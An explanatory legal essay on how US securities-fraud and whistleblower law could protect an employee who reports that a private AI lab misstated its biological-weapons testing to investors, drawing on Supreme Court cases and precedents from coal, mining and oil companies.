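# Securities law as a route to protected disclosure of misstated AI safety practices

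## How false safety claims to investors become a matter for the SEC

In the United States, a company that sells shares or other investments must not deceive the buyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces securities law, can bring charges against companies and executives who do. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has also paid rewards to people who report such deception, and an employer who punishes an employee for going to the SEC can be sued. These rules matter for AI safety, although Congress did not write them with AI in mind. AI companies describe their safety practices while raising very large sums from investors, and some of their employees know whether the descriptions are true.

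Suppose a private AI lab, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, raises $2 billion from investors. The lab tells them in its presentation that every model completes biological-weapons tests before release, but it had already released one model with those tests unfinished. An engineer at the lab knows this and wants to tell someone with the power to act on it without losing her job.

### Why a broken promise is not enough

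The engineer's difficulty is that the early release by itself may have broken a promise but no law. By default, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. There are exceptions for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food processing, but none for AI. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, has a strong general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation.

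LawAI considers a case similar to the engineer's. A company releases a model even though tests show that, with a little prompting to get around its safeguards, it can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who reports this to the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release also violated a law.

Some state laws protect warnings about danger even when no law has been broken. Illinois protects employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, and New York also protects more than reports of illegality. California's SB 53, written for frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch object in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that it protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or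 $1 billion in damage. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

Another reason laws of this kind fit the engineer badly is that she knows a sentence in the investor presentation is false but does not know whether the model is dangerous. The lab did not finish the tests that might have shown whether it is.

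Congress could close the gap. Sayidali and colleagues describe three proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. The strongest is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, which would protect AI employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone broke a law. Much of what AI companies commit to on safety remains voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

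So the engineer needs to identify a law that the lab's conduct may have violated. If the false sentence in the investor presentation amounts to securities fraud, she has a federal violation to report, and federal rules on rewards and retaliation may apply. This also helps her under state law, since section 1102.5 covers reports of federal violations, including those made inside the company.

### The chain of conditions

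For the securities route to work, four things have to hold:

1. **A statement about safety reaches investors.** The lab put its claim in the presentation for a $2 billion funding round, so this part is easy. A promise that appeared only in an internal memo would be much harder to use.
2. **The statement is materially false.** "Material" means important enough that a reasonable investor would probably consider it in deciding whether to invest. (Fraud usually requires a guilty state of mind as well.)
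3. **Someone reports it to a recipient that the law recognises.** For some purposes only the SEC will do. For others a manager is enough. A journalist is usually a poor choice.
4. **The law then protects or rewards that person.** Whether it does depends on who employs her, whom she told and when she told them.

Securities law penalises a lab for misleading investors about its testing while taking their money, but it does not require the lab to test for biological risks. If the lab had told its investors "we released one model before its biological-weapons tests were complete", its safety conduct would have been the same, but the engineer would have no fraud to report, at least on this point.

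The second condition is stricter for a reward than for protection against retaliation. The engineer can receive a reward only if the SEC brings a case and succeeds. For protection under the Dodd-Frank provisions, she need only have "reasonably believed" that the conduct violated the securities laws, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* page. She can therefore be wrong about the fraud and still have a claim if the lab fires her for reporting it.

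### Securities, registration and private placements

A security is a tradable investment such as a share, an option or a note that later converts into shares. The company whose securities are on sale is the issuer. A security does not have to trade on an exchange. Preferred shares that a venture fund buys from a start-up are securities, even though the fund may struggle to resell them for years.

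An issuer can lawfully sell securities either by registering the offering with the SEC or by relying on an exemption. To register, it files a long disclosure document called a registration statement, normally on Form S-1 if it is selling shares to the public for the first time. The exemption that matters most for AI labs covers private placements, which are unregistered sales to selected investors.

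The SEC staff bulletin *Private Placements under Regulation D* explains the loose rules for private placements. Under Rule 506(b), an issuer can raise an unlimited amount from any number of "accredited" investors, who are presumed able to fend for themselves or bear the loss, plus up to 35 others. An individual can qualify as accredited by, for example, having a net worth above $1 million, excluding the family home. An issuer that sells only to accredited investors decides what to disclose. Its main paperwork is Form D, a brief notice due within 15 days of the first sale.

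The exemption frees the issuer from registering a private funding round with the SEC, but the fraud rules still apply in full. In the bulletin's words, any information the issuer provides "must not have any material misstatements", and the issuer must not leave out material facts that investors need in order not to be misled by what it did say. The lab in the example could probably have said nothing about biological-weapons testing, but once it raised the subject, what it said had to be accurate. Even a more guarded sentence, such as "Every model undergoes biological-weapons testing", could have caused trouble, because it might be literally true of a model whose tests had only begun and still mislead an investor.

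The SEC has used this power against people raising money for unlisted firms. The bulletin cites Advanced Equities, a broker that sold unregistered securities in a private energy company. The SEC alleged that the broker told investors the company had an order backlog above $2 billion, when the backlog never exceeded $42 million. Orrick's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the agency charged Ilit Raz, founder of the defunct AI recruitment start-up Joonko, with securities fraud, and that federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment the same day. Neither case concerned safety, but both show that the SEC can bring cases over false statements to investors in unlisted companies.

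The fraud rules apply when a private company sells securities, whether or not it files a Form D. Lawyers for whistleblowers sometimes describe this in a slightly misleading way. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, for example, says that the SEC programme may cover a private company if the company has filed a Form D. A filed form is useful evidence that a sale took place.

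Registration is only a limited check on safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warnings that no sale may take place until the registration takes effect, and that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff review companies' filings and press for better disclosure, but they do not rerun safety tests, such as those for biological-weapons risks.

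The SEC describes its mission as protecting investors, keeping markets fair and orderly, and helping companies raise capital. Its enforcement division investigates violations and brings civil charges in federal court or before an administrative judge, leaving criminal cases to the Department of Justice. The SEC has no particular expertise in whether an AI model is safe. It depends heavily on insiders for facts about a company's safety practices, which is much of the reason it pays for information.

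### Safety frameworks, and why an investor would care

AI developers make safety claims in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a published account of the tests and safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more capable. These tests, called model evaluations, might measure, for example, how much a model could help a novice produce a pathogen. Developers publish a system card alongside a model to report the evaluation results and the safeguards they put in place. It is usually easier to show that a claim in a system card is false, because it describes past events, while a framework consists largely of promises about future conduct.

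Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a working example of a framework, with parts on risk reports, external review and governance. The first version took effect in September 2023, and by July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4. Anyone who says a lab misdescribed its framework to investors therefore has to establish which version applied on the day of the statement. Anthropic also keeps a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, and the lab in the example could easily have copied its slide from a page like that.

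Investors have few means of checking a lab's safety claims. A fund that wants to know whether a lab finished its tests usually has to rely on the lab's own account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and lists whistleblower protection among the main remedies.

A developer's statements to its own prospective shareholders are the best evidence that investors in AI companies would want to know about biological-weapons tests, and not only about revenue and computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Among them are misuse of the company's models, including in biology, and harmful actions by the models themselves. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than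 any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or drop purchases. That dispute is not about testing, but it shows how a disagreement over safeguards can affect sales.

Safety claims also matter to investors because of regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. An investor in a company facing that sort of action would want to know whether its existing safety tests were real.

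Companies list many risks, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a risk factor does not prove that any particular test was material. But the filing weakens the broader argument that safety in general does not matter to investors.

### A fraud rule, a reward, a retaliation claim and a ban on silencing

SEC whistleblower protection involves four separate pieces of law, and an employee can benefit from one without the others.

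The main securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids deception in the purchase or sale of any security. It restricts what the lab may tell investors but does not directly protect the engineer.

The reward is a payment from the SEC and does not restore a lost job. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Debevoise, it is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that Congress created the reward to bring in "specific, timely, and credible information".

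A retaliation claim is an employee's own case against an employer who punishes her for reporting. Two main federal laws allow such claims. Dodd-Frank protects people who report to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies even if they report only to a supervisor, but most AI start-ups are not public companies.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's nondisclosure agreements in July 2024, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that no resulting action has become public.

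| Piece of law | Who falls under it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rule (Rule 10b-5) | Anyone who deceives in connection with buying or selling a security, listed or not | The lab, and potentially the executives behind the presentation |
| Reward (Dodd-Frank) | Individuals whose original information leads to a successful SEC case above the $1 million threshold | The engineer, if she reports and the SEC wins |
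| Retaliation claim (Dodd-Frank) | Employees who reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation | The engineer, if she writes to the SEC first |
| Retaliation claim (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Mainly employees of public companies, including those who report only internally | Probably not the engineer, because the lab is private |
| Ban on silencing (Rule 21F-17) | Anyone who impedes communication with the SEC | The lab, if its contracts or threats stand in her way |

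These differences can affect the engineer's legal options. Suppose she raises the matter only with her manager, and the lab fires her the next week. Even though the presentation is false, she has given the SEC nothing that could earn a reward and has no Dodd-Frank claim, so she must rely on state law. If she had written to the SEC before the lab fired her, she could have a Dodd-Frank claim even if the agency never opened a case.

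Some of these rules depend more than others on the SEC's willingness to enforce them. Debevoise reports that the agency paid whistleblowers only $60 million in its 2025 financial year, a steep fall, and has eased off enforcing Rule 21F-17. But a fired employee can bring a retaliation claim without waiting for the SEC to act. Fraud that the agency does not pursue now could also still be pursued later because, as Debevoise warns its corporate readers, the time limit for bringing securities fraud cases will outlast the current administration.

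## When a false statement about safety practices is securities fraud

The false sentence in the lab's presentation could be securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, or under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which overlaps with the rule.

Rule 10b-5, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), forbids schemes to defraud in part (a) and practices that operate as a fraud in part (c). Part (b), which fits most safety claims, forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths that mislead by leaving out a material fact. Under all three parts, the conduct must be "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". Section 17(a), in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, has three similar parts but covers only conduct "in the offer or sale" of securities, so it applies to sellers, not buyers.

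In a case against the lab, the SEC would have to prove that the lab made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material, that someone responsible had a guilty (or sometimes merely careless) state of mind, and that the statement was linked to a sale of securities.

Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, but they have more to prove. They must show reliance, meaning that they acted on the false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court let courts presume reliance when shares trade on a well-developed market, because the price there reflects public information. No such market exists for the lab's shares, so its investors would have to show that the presentation influenced them. They must also show a loss. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, quotes the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling that "an inflated purchase price will not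 itself constitute" the relevant loss. If the lab's valuation doubles after the funding round, the investors may have no claim.

To establish a violation, the SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a false statement or lost money because of it. Congress authorised it to seek a court order against anyone who is violating the securities laws or is about to, even before any investor has lost money. The engineer's report can therefore be sound even if investors are happy with the company.

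### Facts, opinions, aspirations and silence

What makes a statement false depends on its kind. Labs' safety claims fall into roughly five kinds: statements of present fact, opinions, aspirations, silence and promises.

"We tested every model" is a statement of fact that the lab's own records can disprove. In April 2025 the SEC brought a case of this kind against Albert Saniger, founder of the private AI company Nate, although it concerned what the company's shopping app could do and not its safety. The agency charged him under both section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5. According to Nisli's 2026 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the SEC alleged that he told early investors the app's AI completed between 93 and 97 percent of purchases without human help, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority of orders. He raised over $42 million. Nisli contrasts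 this sort of fabrication with an overstatement of degree, where it is much harder to tell marketing from fraud. The claim that every model completes its tests is closer to the Saniger case, because a single exception makes it false.

The lab could still dispute the meaning of the sentence. It might argue that the model was only an update to an existing one, that a preview for fifty customers was not a release, or that the tests were complete because the automated questions were finished, even though the outside biologists had two weeks of work left. A court would read the sentence as a reasonable investor would, and the lab's published framework could settle what it meant. If the framework lists the biologists' trial among the required tests, the lab will struggle to argue that the tests were complete without it.

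"We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion, and an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) set out the limits in *Omnicare*, a case about a company that had told investors it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The government later sued the company, and investors claimed that the statement had been false. The Court held that they could not win merely by showing that the company was mistaken. An opinion can still create liability in three ways:

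- **The speaker does not hold it.** The lab's chief executive privately thinks that the safeguards are useless.
- **It contains a false fact.** The lab says its safeguards are adequate "because outside experts tested them", and no outside expert did.
- **It misleads investors about its basis.** Investors can expect some real inquiry behind an opinion like this, and expect it to fit what the company knows. If the lab never tested its safeguards, or if its own testers reported that they fail, the statement can mislead even when the chief executive sincerely believes it.

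The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. In its example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if she later proves right. Similarly, if the engineer disagreed with six experienced colleagues about what a finished test showed, the lab would probably not have to tell investors. Her actual complaint is stronger because it concerns whether the lab finished the tests at all.

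Justice Scalia thought the majority had gone too far. In his view, someone who hears an expert's opinion can assume only that the expert did as much checking as he thought adequate. A lab that did little testing but sincerely thought it was enough would be fairly safe under his approach. The majority's approach is the law, but it came from a case about registration statements, which have their own liability rule, section 11. Lower courts have since also applied its reasoning under Rule 10b-5. The Court also stressed that investors expect registration statements to be carefully worded, and a lab could argue that they expect less care from a slide.

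"Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is an aspiration. Lawyers call such language puffery when it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and courts do not treat it as fraud. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court gave the example of an executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. The Court called this "a determinate, verifiable statement", not puffery. The same approach works for AI safety. If a lab says that its "world-leading safety programme tests every model for biological risks before release", anyone with access to the records can check whether it runs those tests. "World-leading" is too vague to check, but it does not turn the rest of the sentence into puffery. Phrases such as "rigorous testing" are harder to classify, and courts have disagreed about similar phrases in cases about industrial safety.

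A lab that says nothing about a subject is usually safe from a fraud claim over it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil did not mention in its public offering documents that an international rule would soon limit sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5 percent. This oil typically contained close to 3 percent. When the company announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell by 41 percent. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" does not violate part (b) of Rule 10b-5, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. The omission must make something the company did say misleading. Justice Sotomayor's illustration, quoted by SCOTUSblog, is the difference between a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he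 had dessert.

If the lab had shown investors a slide listing four models, each marked "biological-weapons tests: passed", and left off the fifth, it would have told a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules against companies that must file reports with it, but the lab is private and files no such reports.

### Promises, and the right to change them

Fraud law judges a statement as of the time the speaker makes it. Suppose a lab promises, "We will pause development if a model crosses this threshold," and means it. A year later a model crosses the threshold, and the lab carries on because a competitor is catching up. This may be a scandal, and even a breach of contract, but the lab did not deceive the people who invested a year earlier, because it told them truthfully what it intended to do.

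A promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so a promise made without that intention is a false statement. In *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company committed securities fraud by selling an option to buy shares in its cable television business while secretly intending never to honour it. Similarly, a lab commits fraud if it sells shares by making a material promise to pause that it has already decided not to keep.

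The later breach is weak evidence that the lab never meant to keep its promise, because people also break promises they once meant. A memo from before the funding round in which executives agree to ignore the threshold would be much stronger evidence. So would signs that the lab never prepared to keep its word, such as promising a demanding set of tests without any staff, budget or dates for them. Dropping the promise a week after the money arrives is also stronger evidence than dropping it after two years.

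A sincere promise can also become a false statement if the lab repeats it after breaking it. Suppose that in January the lab tells investors that it finishes biological-weapons tests before every release, and the statement is true and sincere. In June it skips the tests to meet a launch date, but it has not yet deceived any investor. In September it opens another funding round and reuses the January slide. The slide now falsely describes what the lab does, so the September investors have a complaint that the January investors lack.

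Labs generally reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks, and some, such as Anthropic, revise them often. A revision clause gives a lab some protection. *Omnicare* requires courts to read an opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it, and there is little reason to read a promise differently. An investor who saw the words "we may change this policy at any time" can hardly claim that the lab guaranteed to keep it. If the lab openly replaces testing before release with testing afterwards, and gives the new version to its next investors, it has not misled them about its policy.

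But the right to revise a policy does not cover a lab that leaves the text alone and secretly skips the tests. The lab also cannot rely on a warning that its practice "may change" if the practice has already changed, because the warning is then a half-truth. A revision that takes effect in August does not excuse a false statement that the lab made to investors in July. A promise to publish any change before acting on it may even weaken the lab's position, because it gives investors more reason to treat the published version as current.

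The wording of a clause can also leave a lab with almost no commitment to break. A careful investor would learn almost nothing from "We will complete these tests before release unless we judge that circumstances require otherwise." That statement would still mislead if the lab had already decided to treat every release as an exception.

Congress has also created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, but it applies only in private lawsuits and only to companies that already report to the SEC, so the lab could not use it as a defence against the agency.

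### What a reasonable investor would care about

The false statement must also be material. The standard comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder complained that a document asking for votes on a takeover had left out important facts. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, since companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The fact need not be enough to change the shareholder's vote. *Basic* later adopted the same standard for Rule 10b-5.

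The "total mix" of information can help a defendant. In *TSC*, the document did not mention that the buyer's president chaired the target company's board. But because it disclosed that the buyer owned 34 percent of the target's shares and had nominated five of its ten directors, the Supreme Court refused to treat the missing detail as so obviously important that no trial was necessary. If the lab had given every investor a test log that clearly showed the gap, it could argue that the truth was already in the mix. That argument would be weaker if the log were on page 900 of an online document store.

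Some facts matter mainly because of what might happen next. In *Basic*, a company publicly denied three times that it was in merger negotiations, although its representatives had been meeting the eventual buyer. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed an offer of $46 a share. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that merger talks, because they often fail, are not material until the two sides agree on price and structure. It said the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the probability that the event will occur, balanced against its likely magnitude, in light of everything else the company is doing. A small chance of an enormous event can therefore be material, as can a large chance of a moderate one.

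The Court also rejected the lower court's theory that falsely denying the talks was enough to make them material. Likewise, the lab's lie about the tests is some evidence that it considered them important, but the SEC would still need to show that a reasonable investor would have cared about them.

NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the approach as multiplying probability by magnitude. Some invented numbers show how this might work for a skipped safety test. Suppose that the lab is worth $40 billion, and that two bad things could follow from its early release:

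- There is a 2 percent chance that the model gives serious help with biological weapons, which the full tests would have revealed. The lab would then have to withdraw the model, fight lawsuits and lose customers, at a total cost of $10 billion. Multiplying gives 0.02 × $10 billion = **$200 million**.
- There is a 25 percent chance that the model is harmless but news of the skipped tests gets out, and customers cancel contracts worth $1.2 billion. Multiplying gives 0.25 × $1.2 billion = **$300 million**.

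The expected cost is $500 million. The lab's lawyers would point out that this is only 1.25 percent of the company's value. The SEC's lawyers would answer that it is a quarter of the money the lab was raising, and that investors faced a one-in-fifty chance of the company losing a quarter of its value. Both sides' figures are correct. The calculation is only a guide, because *Basic* sets no figure at which a fact becomes material. The judge or jury has to weigh the circumstances.

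The arithmetic is more useful at the extremes. If the model is small and weak, and the chance of its helping with a weapon is one in 100,000, the first product falls from $200 million to $100,000. If early results had already alarmed the lab's testers and the chance was really 30 percent, that product rises to $3 billion.

The probabilities must be judged as of when the lab made its statement. After a disaster, people tend to think the danger was always obvious, and after two quiet years they tend to think there never was any. The lab has also made the probability harder to estimate by not finishing the tests. For mergers, *Basic* suggests looking at how seriously insiders took the deal, for example whether the board passed resolutions or instructed bankers. Similar signs for a safety test include whether the board discussed it, whether a large customer's contract required it, and whether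 an investor asked about it before committing money. An investor's question would be especially strong evidence, although the standard concerns a reasonable investor, not the particular one who asked.

### What the lab's executives knew

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which the Supreme Court defines as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court established this requirement for investors' lawsuits in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Four years later, the SEC argued that it should have to prove only negligence in its own lawsuits.

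The facts of that case, *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), resemble those of an executive who ignores a warning about a slide. Two brokerage salesmen promoted shares in Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, by telling investors that it would start selling a new small car within six weeks. The company had no such plans. A lawyer for Lawn-A-Mat called the salesmen's manager, Aaron, twice to complain. Aaron assured him that the false claims would stop, but did almost nothing to stop them.

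In *Aaron v. SEC*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and under section 17(a)(1), where words such as "device", "scheme" and "artifice" imply intent. Negligence is enough under section 17(a)(2), which covers obtaining money or property through an untrue statement, and under section 17(a)(3), which covers practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The Court did not decide whether investors can sue under section 17(a) themselves. Appeals courts have since generally held that they can't, so in practice only the government enforces the negligence provisions.

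The Supreme Court has also left open whether recklessness can count as scienter, but nearly all lower courts accept that it can. They usually require conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, in which the risk of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

Much therefore depends on how the false sentence got into the lab's presentation. If the head of fundraising knew about the early release and kept the sentence anyway, she had scienter. If she had heard that a model went out early and deliberately avoided asking about it, she was probably reckless. If she copied the line from last year's slides without checking it with the testing team, she was probably just negligent, and the SEC would have to rely on section 17(a)(2) or (3). If she did check, and the testing team's records wrongly showed the tests as complete, she may have done nothing wrong, and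 the SEC would need to find somebody else at fault.

If the engineer emails the head of fundraising before the sale to say that the tests were skipped for one model, and the slide stays as it is, it becomes very hard to call the falsehood an innocent mistake. The email might help the SEC's case more than it helps her, because Dodd-Frank does not protect her if she tells only a manager.

### Frameworks and system cards published to the world

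A slide that a lab shows investors during a funding round is clearly connected with a sale of securities. The connection is less clear for a safety framework or system card, which a lab posts on its website for customers, researchers and governments.

Rule 10b-5 can cover statements that a company does not address directly to investors. *Basic* concerned statements to the public. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court in New York held that it is enough for a company to speak in a manner reasonably calculated to influence the investing public. The same court went further in *Carter-Wallace* (1998), holding that a drug company's advertisements in medical journals could be connected with trading in its shares if market professionals used them to value the stock. A system card is similar because its main readers are specialists, but an analyst might well study it to judge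 whether a model will sell or run into trouble with regulators.

Someone must still buy or sell a security. This is easy to show for a listed company, whose shares trade all day. A private lab may go months without a transaction, although an employee's sale to an outside fund could be enough under Rule 10b-5, since the seller does not have to be the company. Suppose the lab publishes a false system card in March and corrects it in April, and nobody trades its shares until November. It would be difficult to connect the false card with any sale.

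Section 17(a)(2) is narrower because it applies only if the lab obtains money or property "by means of" the untrue statement. A system card that played no part in the funding round does not meet this requirement. But if the lab includes the card in the documents it sends to investors, or answers their question about biological risk with "see our published framework", it is using the published document to sell shares, which provides the required connection.

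Securities law may or may not cover a false claim that an employee finds in a system card, depending on whether the claim, or a version of it, reached people who were considering an investment.

### The engineer's case, and how it could fail

The lab's claim about its tests is a statement of present fact, and it was false when the lab made it because of the earlier release. The lab used the claim to sell securities, so the claim is clearly connected to the sale, and the presentation helped the lab obtain money.

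Materiality is more open to dispute. The lab would argue that this was one lapse among many releases and that investors mostly asked about revenue. The SEC would reply that the lab chose to make an absolute claim about one of the gravest risks its products pose, in a document meant to persuade people to invest. The SEC's argument is probably stronger, especially if the model was powerful, but the SEC could still lose.

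The engineer is likely to know least about the state of mind behind the statement. She can see the test records and the release date, but she may not know who wrote the slide or what that person had heard. The SEC would need evidence of knowledge or recklessness to use Rule 10b-5 or section 17(a)(1), but it could use section 17(a)(2) and (3) with evidence of carelessness alone.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on each element:

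| Changed fact | Effect on the fraud case |
|---|---|
| The lab released the model early only after the sale had closed | It fails if the lab was sincere. The statement was true when investors bought, and the lab broke its word later |
| The slide read "we are deeply committed to biological safety" | It probably fails, because the statement is puffery |
| The slide read "we believe our biological safeguards are adequate" | It survives only if the lab did not believe this, or misled investors about the basis for its belief |
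| The presentation did not mention biological risks or testing | It fails under part (b) of Rule 10b-5, because this is a pure omission |
| The model was a tiny one that could not plausibly help anyone make a weapon | It probably fails on materiality |
| The author of the slide was careless but honest, and nobody else at fault knew the truth | Rule 10b-5 fails, but section 17(a)(2) and (3) remain available to the SEC |
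| The sentence appeared only in an internal memo that no investor saw | It fails, because the sentence has no connection with a sale |
| The lab clearly corrected the slide before anyone committed money | It probably fails, because investors had the truth when they decided |
| The investors tripled their money | The SEC's case survives, but the investors would struggle to show a loss |

The case in the first row is more complicated if the early release falls between the presentation and the sale, which can be weeks apart. Suppose the slide was accurate on 1 March, the lab released the model with unfinished tests on 20 March, and the investors paid on 10 April. Courts disagree about how far a company must update a statement that was true when it was made. But by 10 April the lab knew its description was out of date, and it took the money without correcting the description. Sellers of shares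 also commonly confirm at the sale that their earlier information is still accurate. If the lab did so on 10 April, it made a new false statement.

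## What courts and the SEC have done with false safety claims in other industries

The closest precedents for securities cases about AI safety claims come from coal, iron ore, oil and aircraft, and a few come from health insurance and software. Almost none of these cases went to trial, which limits what we can conclude from them. In the investors' lawsuits, the important rulings mostly came early, when the company asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge assumes the investors' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to fraud. Congress has made it harder for securities suits to survive this stage than for most other suits. Investors must explain why each statement was misleading and give facts that make guilty intent at least as likely as an innocent explanation. When the SEC sued, the company usually settled, so no judge tested the agency's account of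 the facts.

### Injury rates and stability certificates

Massey Energy, then the fourth-largest coal producer in the United States, had to win back trust after a fire killed two of its miners in 2006. It told investors that safety came first and production second. To back this up, it published the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 full-time employees) that kept a miner off work or on restricted duties. The reported rate was 2.05 for 2007, 1.93 for 2008 and 1.67 for 2009.

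On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. That September the company corrected the three injury rates to 2.63, 2.52 and 2.33. The true rate for 2009 was 40 percent higher than the one investors had seen, although the rate had still fallen over the period. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the federal mine regulator had concluded that managers kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for themselves and a cleaned-up one for inspectors. One miner told investigators that Massey would pay injured men to sit in the bathhouse or stay at home so that the company could avoid the paperwork.

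In March 2012 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia refused to dismiss *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, an investor lawsuit led by a Massachusetts public pension fund. Judge Berger thought a reasonable investor would probably care about Massey's injury rate, partly because the company had emphasized it. Massey had put the rate in press releases, annual reports and talks to analysts, and had told investors that a safe mine is a profitable mine. An AI lab that repeatedly cites its testing record when raising money will similarly find it hard to argue later that investors didn't care about testing.

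Massey also argued that it had hidden nothing, because the regulator's website listed every violation at its mines. This is the "total mix" defence again, and Berger would not accept it without evidence of what investors could really have learned from the website. In any case, the website did not reveal that guards allegedly tipped off miners whenever an inspector arrived.

Intent was harder to establish. Berger, of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, accepted that the executives might not have known the injury figures were wrong, but still found an intent to deceive more likely because they had repeated the figures every quarter for three years while receiving reports of serious violations. According to the investors, regulators had shut down parts of Upper Big Branch 54 times in 2009 alone. The case settled for $265 million in cash, according to *In re Massey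 Energy Co. Securities Litigation* (2014), by the investors' lawyers at Labaton.

The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors that all of its dams were certified as stable and that it followed the "strictest international practices" in assessing them. In January 2019 its Brumadinho dam, which held mining waste, collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale lost more than $4 billion in market value. According to the SEC (2022), the company had known for years that the dam did not meet international standards, and since 2016 it had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates.

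Vale's claim that every dam had a certificate may have been literally true, but if the SEC was right, it was misleading because of how Vale got the certificates. An AI lab could mislead investors in the same way if it hid its worst test results from outside experts and then told investors that those experts had approved its model.

Many of Vale's claims appeared in its sustainability reports, which cover a company's social and environmental record. The SEC still treated them as statements to investors, and alleged that Vale had raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets while hiding the danger. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million (a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in surrendered gains and interest), according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). The settlement was under 1.5 percent of the fall in Vale's market value.

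### Priorities, progress and ethics codes

In the lawsuit over BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, one judge had to decide which of 46 groups of statements could be fraud. BP had been under pressure over safety since 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker examined BP's refineries and made ten recommendations in January 2007. BP then repeatedly told investors that it was improving. In April 2010, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the rig. BP's US-traded shares fell 48 percent in under six weeks.

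The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *In re BP* (2012), held that "Safety remains our number one priority" was too general to support a claim. Judge Ellison took the same view of general statements about "progress" and of the sentence "We document and rigorously follow procedures for safe and effective operating". The last ruling is worrying for anyone relying on a lab's statement that it tests "rigorously", because BP's sentence seems like something an investigator could check.

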